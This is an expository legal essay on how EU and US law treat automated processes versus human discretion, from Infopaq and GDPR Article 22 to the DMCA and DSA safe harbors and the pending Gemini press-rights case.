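# When law prefers automated processes over human discretion, and what that means for oversight

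## What automation, discretion and oversight mean in law

Laws about machines and records often depend on the part that a person played in an outcome. Some protect a party only if a process ran by itself and nobody could steer the result, while others forbid a party to rely on a machine unless a person can correct it. European Union law contains both kinds. Under its 2001 copyright directive, certain temporary copies of a protected work need no permission from the author. In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the European Court of Justice confined this exemption to copies that the process itself deletes, since a person left to decide might keep them. The court accepted in *Infopaq v DDF* (2012) that people may still take part in other steps.

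The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, instead favours human discretion. With some exceptions, its Article 22 forbids a "solely automated decision" that has serious effects on someone, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. A decision still counts as solely automated if a clerk approves whatever the computer proposes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) quotes official guidance that the reviewer should have the "authority and competence to change the decision". Human power over the outcome therefore takes a loan decision outside the GDPR's prohibition, whereas it deprives the copier of an exemption.

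### The basic terms

Discretion is the power to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open, such as a librarian's power to waive a late fee. A fixed rule is an instruction, written before the case arises, that settles the outcome from stated inputs. For example, a library may charge twenty cents for each day a book is late. An automated process reaches its result without a person deciding the individual case, as when the library's computer counts the days and adds the charge to the reader's account.

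Automated processes often apply fixed rules, but a librarian can also apply a fixed rule by hand. Some automated processes work without fixed rules, such as a spam filter that learned from millions of sorted messages, where nobody wrote out the test it applies. A system whose behavior comes from training on data is called a learned model.

Engineers use "automation" more broadly. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, lists three functions: sensing the surroundings, processing data and deciding, and either acting on the world or passing information to people. A parking sensor that beeps is automation in this sense, although the driver still decides when to brake. The legal tests discussed here are narrower and mostly depend on who decided.

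A safe harbor is a legal provision that protects a party from liability if it meets listed conditions. For example, a law could protect householders from claims over falls on an icy path if they had salted it by eight in the morning. A householder would have to prove only that they had salted the path in time, not that it was safe.

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor an automated system and correct, overrule or stop it. An attendant watching a row of self-service checkouts provides oversight, and each decision to void a wrong charge is an override. Assurance is confidence that a process will do what it is supposed to do, justified in a way that others can check. Drivers have assurance about a fuel pump if an inspector has tested and sealed its meter, whether or not they trust the station's owner.

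### Taking part, choosing and knowing

The claim that something happened "without human involvement" can mean that no person took part, that no person had a choice, or that no person knew about it. Suppose an office has to get rid of a customer's file after thirty days.

| How the file goes | Did a person take part? | Did a person have a choice? | Did a person know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timer deletes it | No | No, unless someone may stop the timer | Only if someone reads the log |
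| A clerk deletes it under strict orders | Yes | Not under the rules, though the clerk could disobey | Only if the clerk sees whose file it is |
| A clerk deletes it at will | Yes | Yes | Only if the clerk looks before deleting |

Whether people know about an action is separate from whether they take part in it or have a choice about it. The clerk under orders may delete files from a list of numbers without ever learning whose they were, while a manager who reads the timer's log each evening knows of every deletion but takes part in none. If that manager also has a button that cancels a deletion, the manager has a choice without taking part, as in much human oversight. On most days the manager does nothing, but each file is deleted only because the manager allowed it.

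The clerk under strict orders is the awkward case. The orders leave no outcome open, so the clerk has no discretion, but the clerk can still forget or refuse. Whether a law should treat this clerk like the timer depends on what the law is for. If the worry is favoritism, strict orders and an occasional audit may be enough. If the worry is that a copy will survive, a clerk who can fail to act is exactly the risk, and the timer does better. (Timers fail too, of course, and a broken one keeps every file.)

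These distinctions are even harder to draw in real offices. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe Dutch officials who, by the early 1980s, could do little with a student's grant application except accept or reject the computer's proposal. The officials were formally responsible for the assessment, but in practice they pressed a button to accept. A student could not have told from the letter how much judgment lay behind the decision. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser treat it as a separate question whether it matters that people *appear* to be involved in a decision, apart from whether they are.

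### Rules, standards and the people who write them

Timers and strict orders both require someone to decide the outcome in advance. Legal theorists discuss whether to decide in advance or case by case as a choice between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometers an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when a legal command gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or an official gives a standard its content afterwards.

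Rules also usually take more work to create than standards, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, both for the person who must guess what "reasonable" will turn out to mean and for the adjudicator who must later decide. The choice between them therefore depends partly on the number of cases. If a rule takes 10,000 more hours to draft than a standard and saves half an hour in each case, it breaks even at 20,000 cases. The Dutch tax authority handles about 11 million returns a year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). At that rate, it would on average pass the break-even point within a day. Computers decide about 90 percent of those returns, and in 2014 they also decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications.

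Another advantage of rules, according to Kaplow, is that people are more likely to follow them than standards whose content is set later, provided they can easily find out how the rules apply to what they plan to do. Much of a safe harbor's appeal is that a party can check its conditions before acting.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restated, twenty years later, the distinction between when a law's content is set and how detailed it is. A rule can be one number or a tax table of a thousand lines. The familiar complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is often about too little detail, which a longer rule could fix. Computers make longer rules more practical because they apply a thousand lines about as easily as one, but they don't help with circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the table.

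Automating a decision tends to move discretion rather than abolish it, because somebody has to write the program. Bovens and Zouridis traced this shift in two Dutch agencies. Officials in charge of student grants once had enormous latitude. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. From the mid-1960s, computers took over one step after another, and each automated step forced the agency to standardize the steps before it. A template for the decision letter required categories of cases, which required a standard assessment, which required a form that asked for the same facts every time. A 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail. After that, the computer decided, and a person assessed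 an application only if the student objected.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. A driver who showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing could hope for a reduction from the prosecutor. The new law allowed no such reduction. A camera photographs the license plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computer issues a fixed fine whatever the circumstances.

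Yet people in both agencies still had to choose definitions, give vague statutory terms a precise meaning and decide which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion had passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. An administrative court rejected one of these designers' choices, the interpretation of the travel expense provisions built into the student grant software. A designer's misreading of a statute affects everyone the program covers, not just one caseworker's applicants. But because the program repeats the same error in every case, a single successful challenge can expose it.

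Zouridis and colleagues still see discretion shifting toward programmers and, more recently, data analysts. But they also cite work by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found in 2007 that front-line staff in such agencies kept room for interpretation. The technology had concealed their discretion rather than moved it. An official who enters the facts can choose them with the result in mind. How much discretion automation takes from front-line staff therefore depends on who or what supplies the inputs. A roadside camera leaves them much less than a form that an official fills in.

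### How law puts people in the loop or keeps them out

Policymakers usually speak of a "human in the loop". Crootof and colleagues define this as a person involved in one particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. They deliberately include people who have no real effect on the decision, because many laws create such roles. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count only people with some meaningful influence.

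Whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. An elevator without an operator has no human in the loop if its task is to move the car to the requested floor, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Article 22 of the GDPR raises the same difficulty because it focuses on the final decision and can leave out an earlier automated step that almost entirely determined it.

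Crootof and colleagues sort the law's influence into four kinds. Some laws *require* a person to be involved. When a government agency in Colorado uses facial recognition to make a decision with legal effects, a trained person with authority to change the decision must review it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems more generally.

Other laws encourage human involvement without requiring it. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US statute, exempts some medical software from regulation as a device if its makers intend a health professional to be able to review the basis for its recommendations. A developer who keeps a doctor in the process can therefore avoid an expensive approval. The exemption depends on the doctor's intended role, not on whether doctors catch the software's mistakes.

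Law can also *discourage* human involvement, sometimes just by not requiring it. No American rule makes a person approve every stock trade, and a firm that required this anyway could not compete with algorithms that act in millionths of a second.

As for laws that *prohibit* a human in the loop, the three authors knew of none in 2023, although the legal scholar Orly Lobel had proposed such bans for some situations. The nearest relatives they found were mandatory sentencing laws and the tables that fix workers' compensation for each type of injury. These leave the judge or the official in place and take away the choice, so they resemble the clerk under strict orders and not the timer. (Later court decisions gave judges much of their sentencing discretion back.)

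The copyright exemption for temporary copies does more than discourage human discretion but stops short of prohibiting it. A firm may let a clerk decide when to delete its copies if it has the authors' permission. Without permission, the firm loses the exemption by letting the clerk decide. Stock traders drop human approval because of competition, which the law leaves alone, whereas here the law itself gives firms a benefit for excluding human choice.

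### When adding or removing a person backfires

Lawmakers who use any of these tools may undermine the value they meant to protect. Jones argued in 2015 that legislators and courts tend to respond to an automation problem by "simply inserting or removing a human from the loop", and that this often leaves that value more exposed than before. Jones draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts and rare breakdowns to an operator who is by then out of practice.

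Three of Jones's five cases concern removing people from a process. The first is an American law of 1893 that required automatic couplers on freight cars. Railway injuries at first rose after it. The second is the red-light camera, which cut the number of drivers who run red lights. But drivers brake differently where they expect a camera, and rear-end collisions rose at many intersections. The third is the constitutional law of searches. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a hidden beacon did not invade a suspect's privacy until agents monitored it. Jones argues that tying the invasion to a human observer encouraged agencies to build systems that collect enormous amounts of data before anyone looks at it.

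The other two cases concern inserting a human into an automated process. US rules on political calls to mobile phones require prior consent for automated calls but not for manually dialed ones, though people are bothered by the unwanted call itself, however it is dialed. The European right to a human decision, which already existed in a 1995 directive, came with exceptions that badly weakened it. Jones also objects that a person who can step outside the system that processes everyone else may receive the kind of favor the system was meant to end.

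Five cases cannot show how often this happens, and Jones concedes that they may not reflect a general trend. Some are also stronger evidence than others. An increase in rear-end collisions shows that drivers adapt to cameras, but determining whether an intersection became more dangerous would require counting the side-on crashes avoided and comparing the injuries. Jones gives a judgment about the European legal right but no measurements.

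Other scholars support this explanation of the cases. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers assume that combining humans and machines will give the strengths of both, and overlook the new errors that arise when one hands over to the other. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that human and machine decision-making are not readily compatible, which makes combining them extremely complicated.

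Much of the thesis depends on the word "simply". The thesis is a strong objection to the rule on political calls, because whether a human dials has little to do with the harm. It is a weaker objection to the rule on temporary copies, because the harm the court wanted to prevent was the person's freedom to keep the copy.

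## Temporary copies, transmission and caching without human choice

Computers copy whatever they handle. A laptop showing a newspaper article holds the text in its memory, and the network that carried the article made further copies on the way. The EU's 2001 copyright directive lets authors authorise or prohibit even temporary copies of their works, so without an exemption, people would need permission to read a web page.

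Article 5(1) of the directive provides the exemption. A copy needs no permission if it meets five conditions:

1. It is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental, which means roughly that it disappears when the process no longer needs it, or that it is a by-product with no life of its own.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
4. Its sole purpose is to enable either a lawful use of the work or its transmission in a network, by an intermediary, between other people.
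5. It has no independent economic significance, so nobody profits from the copy apart from the use that it makes possible.

A copy must meet all five conditions to be exempt. The European Court of Justice interprets them strictly because the exemption departs from the general rule that copying needs consent. Under Article 5(5), the exemption must also not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

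Nothing in this wording mentions people, or the lack of them. The court added that requirement in its 2009 *Infopaq* judgment.

### Infopaq, copy by copy

Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company, emailed its customers summaries of newspaper articles on subjects they had chosen. Employees registered each newspaper in a database by hand, cut off its spine and scanned the loose pages. Software then converted the scans to text and searched it for the customer's keywords. For every match, it stored the keyword with the five words before it and the five after, and recorded how far into the text the keyword appeared. Infopaq then printed a cover sheet with these extracts. On one sheet from 2005, the name of the telecommunications group TDC was listed as appearing 73 percent of the way through the text, with a fragment of a sentence about the group's expected sale.

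DDF, an association of Danish newspaper publishers, objected that Infopaq had not asked for consent. It counted four copies.

| Copy | How it disappears | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Image file of the page | Software deletes it after the conversion to text | May be transient if the deletion is automatic |
| Text file of the page | Software deletes it after the search | May be transient if the deletion is automatic |
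| Stored extract of 11 words | The evidence did not show | The Danish court must find out |
| Printed extract of 11 words | Somebody destroys the paper | Not transient |

The court held that copying even part of a sentence can infringe copyright if that part expresses the author's own intellectual creation. It left the Danish court to decide whether these 11-word extracts did. It added that searching an article for many keywords could produce enough extracts to reconstruct long passages of it.

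The court explained why deletion must be automatic in paragraphs 61 to 70 of the judgment. A transient copy exists so that a technological process can finish, so it must not outlast what the process needs. Authors also need legal certainty that it will not. If storage and deletion depend on "discretionary human intervention", especially by the person using the works, nothing guarantees that this person will delete the copy, or do so on time. The process must therefore delete the copy automatically once the copy has served its function.

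Under this reasoning, the printout clearly failed. Paper lasts until somebody destroys it, and Infopaq's process left the printout intact. Whether the extract survived therefore depended entirely on Infopaq's wishes. Because this one copy failed, Infopaq could not run the process as it stood without consent, and the court did not test the remaining conditions.

The court objected to *discretionary* intervention in paragraph 62, but in paragraph 64 it required deletion without any human intervention. The clerk under strict orders would arguably satisfy paragraph 62, but not paragraph 64. The stricter wording better fits the court's worry about surviving copies.

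The judgment is weaker where it relies on the directive's preamble, which lists browsing and caching as examples of exempt copying. (A cache stores recently used material so that the computer need not fetch it again.) The court said that computers by definition create and delete such copies without human intervention. That claim is not in the preamble, and readers have more influence over their browsers than the court recognized.

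Even with automatic deletion, someone controls the software. An engineer at Infopaq could have set the timer to a year, or switched it off. Keeping copies for a year would break the rule that a copy must last no longer than necessary, but the court did not discuss who might tamper with the program. Still, a publisher's expert could examine the program once and learn what it would do to every later page, as long as nobody changed it. The expert could not check a clerk's future file-by-file decisions this way.

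The court's suspicion of human choice applied only to what happened to the copies after Infopaq's machines had made them, so the ruling does not show a general preference for machines over people. Both sides agreed, according to paragraph 23, that a firm doing the same work by hand did not need the publishers' consent. Its employees could read each newspaper, pick out articles that contained the agreed keywords and write a cover sheet giving each keyword and its place in the paper. They could use as much judgment as they liked, because a person who reads a newspaper makes no copy of it. Infopaq needed an exemption only because its machines copied every page.

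### When a person starts or ends the process

The Danish Supreme Court then referred more questions to the European court, including whether it mattered that employees put the pages into the scanner by hand. In the 2012 order usually known as Infopaq II, the European court answered that a person may start a technological process, and that a copy can be an essential part of the process even if it is made at the very beginning or end.

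The court also explained the conditions on purpose and profit. Summarizing an article was a lawful use, since neither EU nor Danish law restricted it. Copies that made the work faster had no independent economic significance if the gain came only through that lawful use and the copying did not change the work. Under the two rulings, Infopaq could choose the newspapers, the keywords and the hour of the scan, but not how long the copies lasted.

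Web browsers made this division harder to maintain. Meltwater, another monitoring company, searched news websites and gave its customers reports containing headlines, short extracts and links. The Newspaper Licensing Agency, which licenses articles for British publishers, wanted the customers to hold licenses as well. The customers accepted that they needed one for reports sent by email, because an email stays on the recipient's computer until the recipient decides to delete it. They denied that they needed one just to view the same report on Meltwater's website.

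In *Public Relations Consultants Association v Newspaper Licensing Agency* (2013), the UK Supreme Court concluded that customers of a media monitoring service did not need the publishers' permission to read its reports online. Viewing a web page puts one copy on the screen and another in the browser's cache. The publishers argued that users control both copies, since they decide when to close the page and can change the cache settings. Lord Sumption, who wrote the judgment, held that browsing creates the copies automatically and that the relevant human decision was to visit the page. Saving or printing the report would be a separate decision and would require permission. He added that reading an infringing article on paper had never been an infringement, and that the publishers' view would make infringers of millions of ordinary internet users.

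Because the point mattered across the Union, the Supreme Court asked the European court to confirm it. That court did so in 2014 (case C-360/13), but on a different ground for each of the two copies. The copy on the screen was transient because the computer deleted it when the user left the page. It did not matter that a person's action ended the process, provided that deletion then followed automatically.

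The copy in the cache was harder to fit into this reasoning because it remains after the user leaves the page. The court held that this copy was *incidental*, since users could not create it outside the browsing process and it had no purpose apart from that process. The court did not decide whether the copy was also transient, because Article 5(1) does not require a copy to be both.

A good part of the 2009 guarantee survives for the on-screen copy, which lasts only while the user keeps the page open. But a user who leaves a page open for a month has a copy for a month. The court's answer that the process is still running lets the user decide how long the process "needs", a freedom Infopaq did not have with its text files.

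Deletion is less certain for cached copies. The court noted that new content normally replaces old content in a cache after some time, depending on the cache's size and how much the user browses. Replacement stops when the user stops browsing, so a laptop left in a drawer may keep last year's newspaper pages indefinitely without any decision by its owner. The publisher is then protected mostly because old cached pages are of little use to anyone, rather than because they are certain to be deleted.

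This result is sensible for readers of web pages, and hard to avoid if people are to use the internet. But it makes automatic deletion less of a general principle than paragraph 64 suggests. The rule still matters when keeping a copy is valuable in itself, as it was for Infopaq's printed extracts and the reports in Meltwater's emails.

### Who makes a copy when a machine obeys

American law has no general equivalent of Article 5(1), but its courts have dealt with much the same problem by asking who made the copy. Direct infringement does not require knowledge or bad intent, so a company whose computers copy millions of messages could owe damages for works that nobody there had seen.

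*Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995) offered a solution. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted writings by the church's founder to an online discussion group. He connected through a small bulletin board, which reached the internet through a larger provider, Netcom. Netcom's computers automatically copied his messages, kept them for eleven days and passed them to other computers around the world.

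Judge Ronald Whyte held that Netcom had not directly infringed. Even if copyright liability was strict, it required "some element of volition or causation", which was missing when someone else used the company's system to make a copy. He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public can use, and reasoned that if Netcom were a direct infringer, the operator of every other computer that had carried Erlich's messages would be one too. American lawyers call this element volitional conduct, meaning the act of choice that makes someone the direct maker of a copy.

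Because the copying was automatic, Netcom was not treated as the copier, but it could still be liable if it later learned of the infringement and failed to act. The church's lawyers had told it about the postings and it had done nothing, so Whyte left open whether it was liable for knowingly contributing to Erlich's infringement.

Cablevision, a New York cable company, tested the principle in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). It offered customers a video recorder housed in the company's building. When a customer at home chose a program and pressed a button, Cablevision's machines recorded it on hard disk space set aside for that customer. Film studios and television networks argued that Cablevision was copying their programs. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made the recording, just as if the recorder had been in the customer's home.

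The court distinguished a customer who asks an employee to make a copy from one who gives a command to a machine that "automatically obeys commands". Courts had held copy shops liable for photocopies that their staff made to order, even though an employee who copies whatever customers bring in has no more say over the content than Cablevision's recorder did. This test again treats a clerk under strict orders differently from a machine, but for a different reason. The European court feared that a person might fail to delete the copy, while the American court was looking for the person whose act caused it. An employee at a photocopier performs that act with or without discretion.

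Cablevision did make one choice, since it decided which channels customers could record. The judges accepted that this gave it some control over the content, but found the choice too remote from any particular copy. (They also dealt with the short stretches of every program that passed through Cablevision's equipment before any recording. None of this data stayed for more than 1.2 seconds, which was too brief to count as a copy at all.)

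Aereo, a start-up, designed its business around the Cablevision ruling. It filled a building with thousands of antennas, each about the size of a dime. The system did nothing until a subscriber selected a program that was on air. It then assigned one antenna to that subscriber, made a separate recording and streamed it with a delay of a few seconds. Judge Denny Chin, dissenting in the New York appeals court, called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance" that the company had over-engineered to escape the Copyright Act. Chin had ruled against Cablevision as a trial judge, and the appeals court had overturned his decision.

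In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three against Aereo in a case about performing works to the public, not copying them. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion compared Aereo to the early cable companies, which Congress had deliberately brought within copyright law in 1976. Cable companies transmitted constantly, while Aereo's equipment transmitted only when a user clicked, but Breyer reasoned that neither viewers nor broadcasters would notice the difference. He accepted that a user's involvement might matter in other cases.

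Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent gives the clearest account of volitional conduct. He argued that a video-on-demand service performs the films it offers because it chooses them, whereas Aereo did not choose any content and so did not perform it, though it might be liable for helping its subscribers infringe. On his view, a company is the direct actor if it selects the content, and how much of its equipment runs unattended hardly matters to that question.

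*Aereo* is a serious objection to any test that depends only on who pressed the button, because a company can almost always arrange for the customer to press it, with the same effect on the broadcaster. The objection is weaker against a test of who selects the material, because a company can pass that test only by actually giving up the selection. Lower courts have kept the requirement of volitional conduct since 2014. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), for example, a federal appeals court in California held the property website Zillow liable for 3,921 photographs of houses that Zillow's moderators had selected and tagged for a searchable collection. The court did not hold Zillow directly liable for other photographs that Zillow's software had handled automatically.

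### The American safe harbors for conduits and caches

Congress gave network companies firmer protection in 1998, through section 512 of the Copyright Act. An early House committee report on the bill described it as codifying the result in *Netcom*. Two of the section's several safe harbors, for transmission and for caching, require an automated process. A separate safe harbor covers services that store files for their users, and it depends largely on what the company and its moderators know.

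Section 512(a) covers a company that transmits or routes material or provides connections for it, including any short-term storage on the way. An internet provider that carries an email with a pirated song attached owes no damages if it meets five conditions:

- Someone other than the provider started the transmission. The sender pressed "send", not the provider.
- The transmission and storage took place through an "automatic technical process without selection of the material" by the provider.
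- The provider did not choose the recipients, except as an automatic response to someone's request. A mail server may look up the address on the message, but may not add its own list of readers.
- Nobody other than the expected recipients could ordinarily reach a stored copy, and the copy stayed available to those recipients no longer than the transmission reasonably required.
- The provider did not modify the content.

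To meet the condition about selection, a provider must use an automatic process and must not select the material itself. The committee reports use a radio station as their example of selection, which they describe as an editorial function. A station's computer may play songs all night with nobody in the building, but the staff still chose the songs, so automatic operation alone is not enough. In 1998 lawmakers could assume that any selection would trace back to a person, but learned models later made that assumption less reliable.

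Section 512(a) is also less strict about deletion than the court was in *Infopaq*. It limits how long a copy may stay available and to whom, but does not specifically require a machine to delete it. In *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004), a federal appeals court accepted that AOL's storage of discussion group messages for fourteen days was "intermediate and transient". The network needs only a fraction of a second to deliver a message, but users read at their own pace, and the court counted the time in which they might collect a message as part of the transmission.

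Section 512(b) protects caching. If a hundred customers of one internet provider want the same newspaper's front page, the provider can fetch it for the first and keep a copy for the other ninety-nine. For the protection to apply, the newspaper must have put the page online itself, the first customer must have requested it, and the provider must have stored it through an automatic technical process in order to serve later requests. Section 512(b) does not repeat the phrase about selection.

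It does contain five further conditions, most of which keep the website in control of its own page:

- The provider passes the page on unmodified.
- It follows the website's instructions for refreshing the page, if they use a standard protocol, so that readers don't get yesterday's front page.
- It does not interfere with technology that reports back to the website, such as a counter of visits.
- It respects a password or a fee that the website requires for access.
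- If the website posted the page without the copyright owner's permission, the provider removes its copy promptly after a proper notice.

The last condition involves a person again, but leaves them little to decide. The provider must remove its copy only if the original has already gone from the website or a court has ordered its removal. The provider's staff must check that the notice confirms this and then remove the copy. They don't have to judge whether the page was lawful, because somebody else has already done so.

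In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court applied the provision to a search engine. Blake Field, a lawyer, put 51 of his own writings on a website and sued Google when its results offered "cached" copies of them. He knew that a line of code would keep Google from storing the pages, but he left it out. The judge held that Google was not a direct infringer, because its system responded automatically when a user clicked on the cached link. The judge also held that section 512(b) protected Google, although it kept the pages for about 14 to 20 days. The provision requires that material be sent from the website at the direction of someone other than the publisher. The judge counted Google as that person because its crawler, a program that collects web pages, had requested the page. That is a generous reading, because it lets a company start the transmission itself, while the statute seems to expect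 a customer to do so.

Both safe harbors require more than automatic processing. Under section 512(i), a provider must also adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Cox, an American internet provider, lost its protection in *BMG v. Cox* (2018) because its staff had not seriously applied such a policy. They had closed some customers' accounts and then routinely reopened them. No employee had selected any of the songs that passed through Cox's network. To keep its protection, Cox had to leave the transmission alone and also make decisions about its customers.

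### The European rules for conduits and caches

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation, contains similar safe harbors, which the EU first enacted in 2000. They cover more than copyright, so a provider that meets the conditions is not liable for defamation or any other unlawful content that passes through its network.

Article 4 protects a "mere conduit", such as a company that provides internet access. The provider must not start the transmission, select its receiver, or select or modify the information. Article 4 also covers storage during transmission if it is "automatic, intermediate and transient", serves only the transmission and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary. Article 5 protects a cache whose only purpose is to make onward transmission more efficient or secure. Its conditions closely follow the American ones. The provider must leave the information unmodified, respect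 the website's rules on access and updating, not interfere with the collection of data about use, and remove its copy when it actually learns that the original has been removed or that an authority has ordered its removal.

Section 512(a) applies "automatic" to both transmission and storage, while the European wording applies it only to storage. This probably makes little practical difference, because a person who read each message and decided whether to forward it would be selecting the information and would fail Article 4 anyway. The regulation's preamble also limits the protection to services that process information neutrally, in a merely technical and automatic way, and denies it to a provider whose active role gives it knowledge or control of the information.

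A conduit that passes the test by leaving traffic alone is immune from damages, but a court can still order it to change how it runs its network. Tobias McFadden, a shop owner near Munich, left his wireless network open, and somebody used it to offer a piece of music for download. In 2016 the European court held, under the older version of Article 4, that McFadden owed Sony no damages, but that a national court could order him to protect the network with a password and make users identify themselves first. American courts can do this too, but section 512(j) limits them to a short list of orders against conduits, such as closing a particular subscriber's account.

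These safe harbors apply alongside Article 5(1) of the copyright directive. A conduit can rely on both, but someone reading a page in a browser needs Article 5(1) because they are not transmitting anything for others. The two sets of rules differ mainly in why they exclude human choice. *Infopaq* excludes a person's choice about deletion because the person might keep the work. The rules for conduits exclude choices about content and recipients because a company that makes them resembles a publisher. An internet provider could let an engineer decide, within reason, when to clear a storage disk and still be a mere conduit, whereas a press monitoring firm that did this would lose its exemption.

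### Copies that a chatbot makes

Chatbots that look things up on the web make technical copies that neither set of rules was designed for. When a user asks Google's chatbot Gemini about the news, its software can fetch articles from websites and feed their text to the language model, which writes an answer. Nobody at Google sees the articles during this process, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

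Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google over this practice. Its example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. When a user asked Gemini to summarize the article, the answer described a pool that the article had not mentioned. It gave the pool's dimensions as 25 meters long, 15 wide and 5 deep and its volume as 1,000 cubic meters, although a pool of that size would hold 1,875. Like Company relies on the right that press publishers received in 2019 over online uses of their publications, and Article 5(1) applies to this right as it does to copyright.

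According to *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Google has argued that Gemini produces its answers without storing or retrieving copies of the original articles. But Google also invokes the exceptions for temporary copies, presumably in case the judges find that it did copy the articles.

On 3 November 2026 the court received the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). Advocates general are the court's independent advisers, who propose an answer before the judges deliberate. Szpunar accepts that retrieval may involve technical copies of press articles. These copies are "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances.

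The Court of Justice's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two circumstances that determine whether a chatbot's use of an article falls within the publisher's right. One is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, notably by bypassing an effective barrier such as a paywall. The other is whether the answer only reports facts or recognizably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the user no longer needs to read the original. Lawful access looks like the more important factor for the copies made while producing the answer, since the answer's form concerns what the user receives. Rijo adds that, in Szpunar's view, the dolphin answer probably did not infringe.

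Neither factor depends on whether a person had a choice. The opinion also gives Google little credit for the fact that users ask the questions and machines produce the answers. The Court of Justice reports that, in Szpunar's view, a chatbot's provider is responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. In *Cablevision*, the customer counted as the copier because the customer pressed the button. Under Szpunar's approach, the company that built and sells the system can remain responsible however automatically it runs, which is closer to the majority's position in *Aereo*.

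Szpunar also discusses the training of language models, although he considers the questions it raises hypothetical in this case. He would generally permit training under another exception, Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive, which covers automated analysis of text and data. Article 4 lets users with lawful access to a work keep copies for as long as the analysis requires. Unlike *Infopaq*, it does not require the process to delete them automatically, so European lawmakers were evidently willing, at least there, to accept a time limit that people carry out themselves. Publishers can instead protect their works from commercial analysis by reserving their rights.

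The court had not ruled by 16 November, when Schrepel (2026) described the case as still pending in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, and Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges. If they turn to Article 5(1), they will need to know what happens to an article's text after Gemini has answered. Software that discards the text at once would fit *Infopaq* fairly well, even though a user's question started the process. If the text is kept for the next user's question, the copies would be harder to defend as transient, and Google would have to show that they were incidental, like those in a browser's cache. Either way, the copying must also serve a lawful use.

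## Legal duties that begin only when a person has looked

A conduit can lose its protection by choosing what to carry, while a company that stores its users' files more often loses it by finding out what they contain. Many legal duties similarly begin when a party knows something, and courts usually judge what a party knows by what its staff know.

Suppose a warehouse must hand over stolen goods as soon as it knows it has them. Workers who open the crates will sometimes find stolen goods, and the warehouse must then hand them over or pay. If a conveyor moves the crates unopened, the warehouse has no such duty because it doesn't learn what is inside, though it may hold just as much stolen property. Using the conveyor helps the owner in court by keeping the owner ignorant, whether or not it handles crates better than people do.

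### Websites that check what their users post

Section 512(c) of the US Copyright Act protects a website from damages over infringing files that it stores at a user's direction. The website loses this protection if it knows of infringing material, or of facts that would make the infringement obvious to an ordinary person ("red flag" knowledge), and does not remove the material promptly. It must also respond to proper notices from copyright owners, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. But under section 512(m) it need not monitor its users, so it may leave the search for infringing files to the owners.

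The most popular community on the blogging service LiveJournal was the celebrity gossip forum "Oh No They Didn't". Volunteers moderated it under a leader whom LiveJournal paid. They checked users' submissions against the forum's rules, including those on copyright, and published about a third. Between 2010 and 2014, the published posts included 20 photographs belonging to the agency Mavrix, which sued LiveJournal without first sending a notice.

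A trial judge ruled for LiveJournal because users had submitted the photographs. In *Mavrix Photographs v. LiveJournal* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. It held that what mattered was who had *posted* the photographs, and the moderators had done that. The law would treat the moderators' decisions as LiveJournal's own if they were its agents, which depended largely on how much the company controlled them. The court left the question of whether they were agents for a trial.

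The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Ninth Circuit Holds Website Can Lose DMCA Safe Harbor* (2017), observed that LiveJournal might in theory have done better if it had not overseen its volunteers. An industry group that had supported LiveJournal in court objected that the ruling wrongly discouraged moderators, in the Disruptive Competition Project's *The Ninth Circuit's Erroneous Discouragement of Moderators in Mavrix v. LiveJournal*.

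The complaint is only partly fair. A gossip forum that publishes the best third of its submissions resembles a magazine, and there is nothing odd about holding a magazine responsible for its contents. But LiveJournal's moderators chose posts and checked for copyright problems in the same review, so a company that wanted to avoid responsibility for choosing posts would have a reason to drop the copyright checks too.

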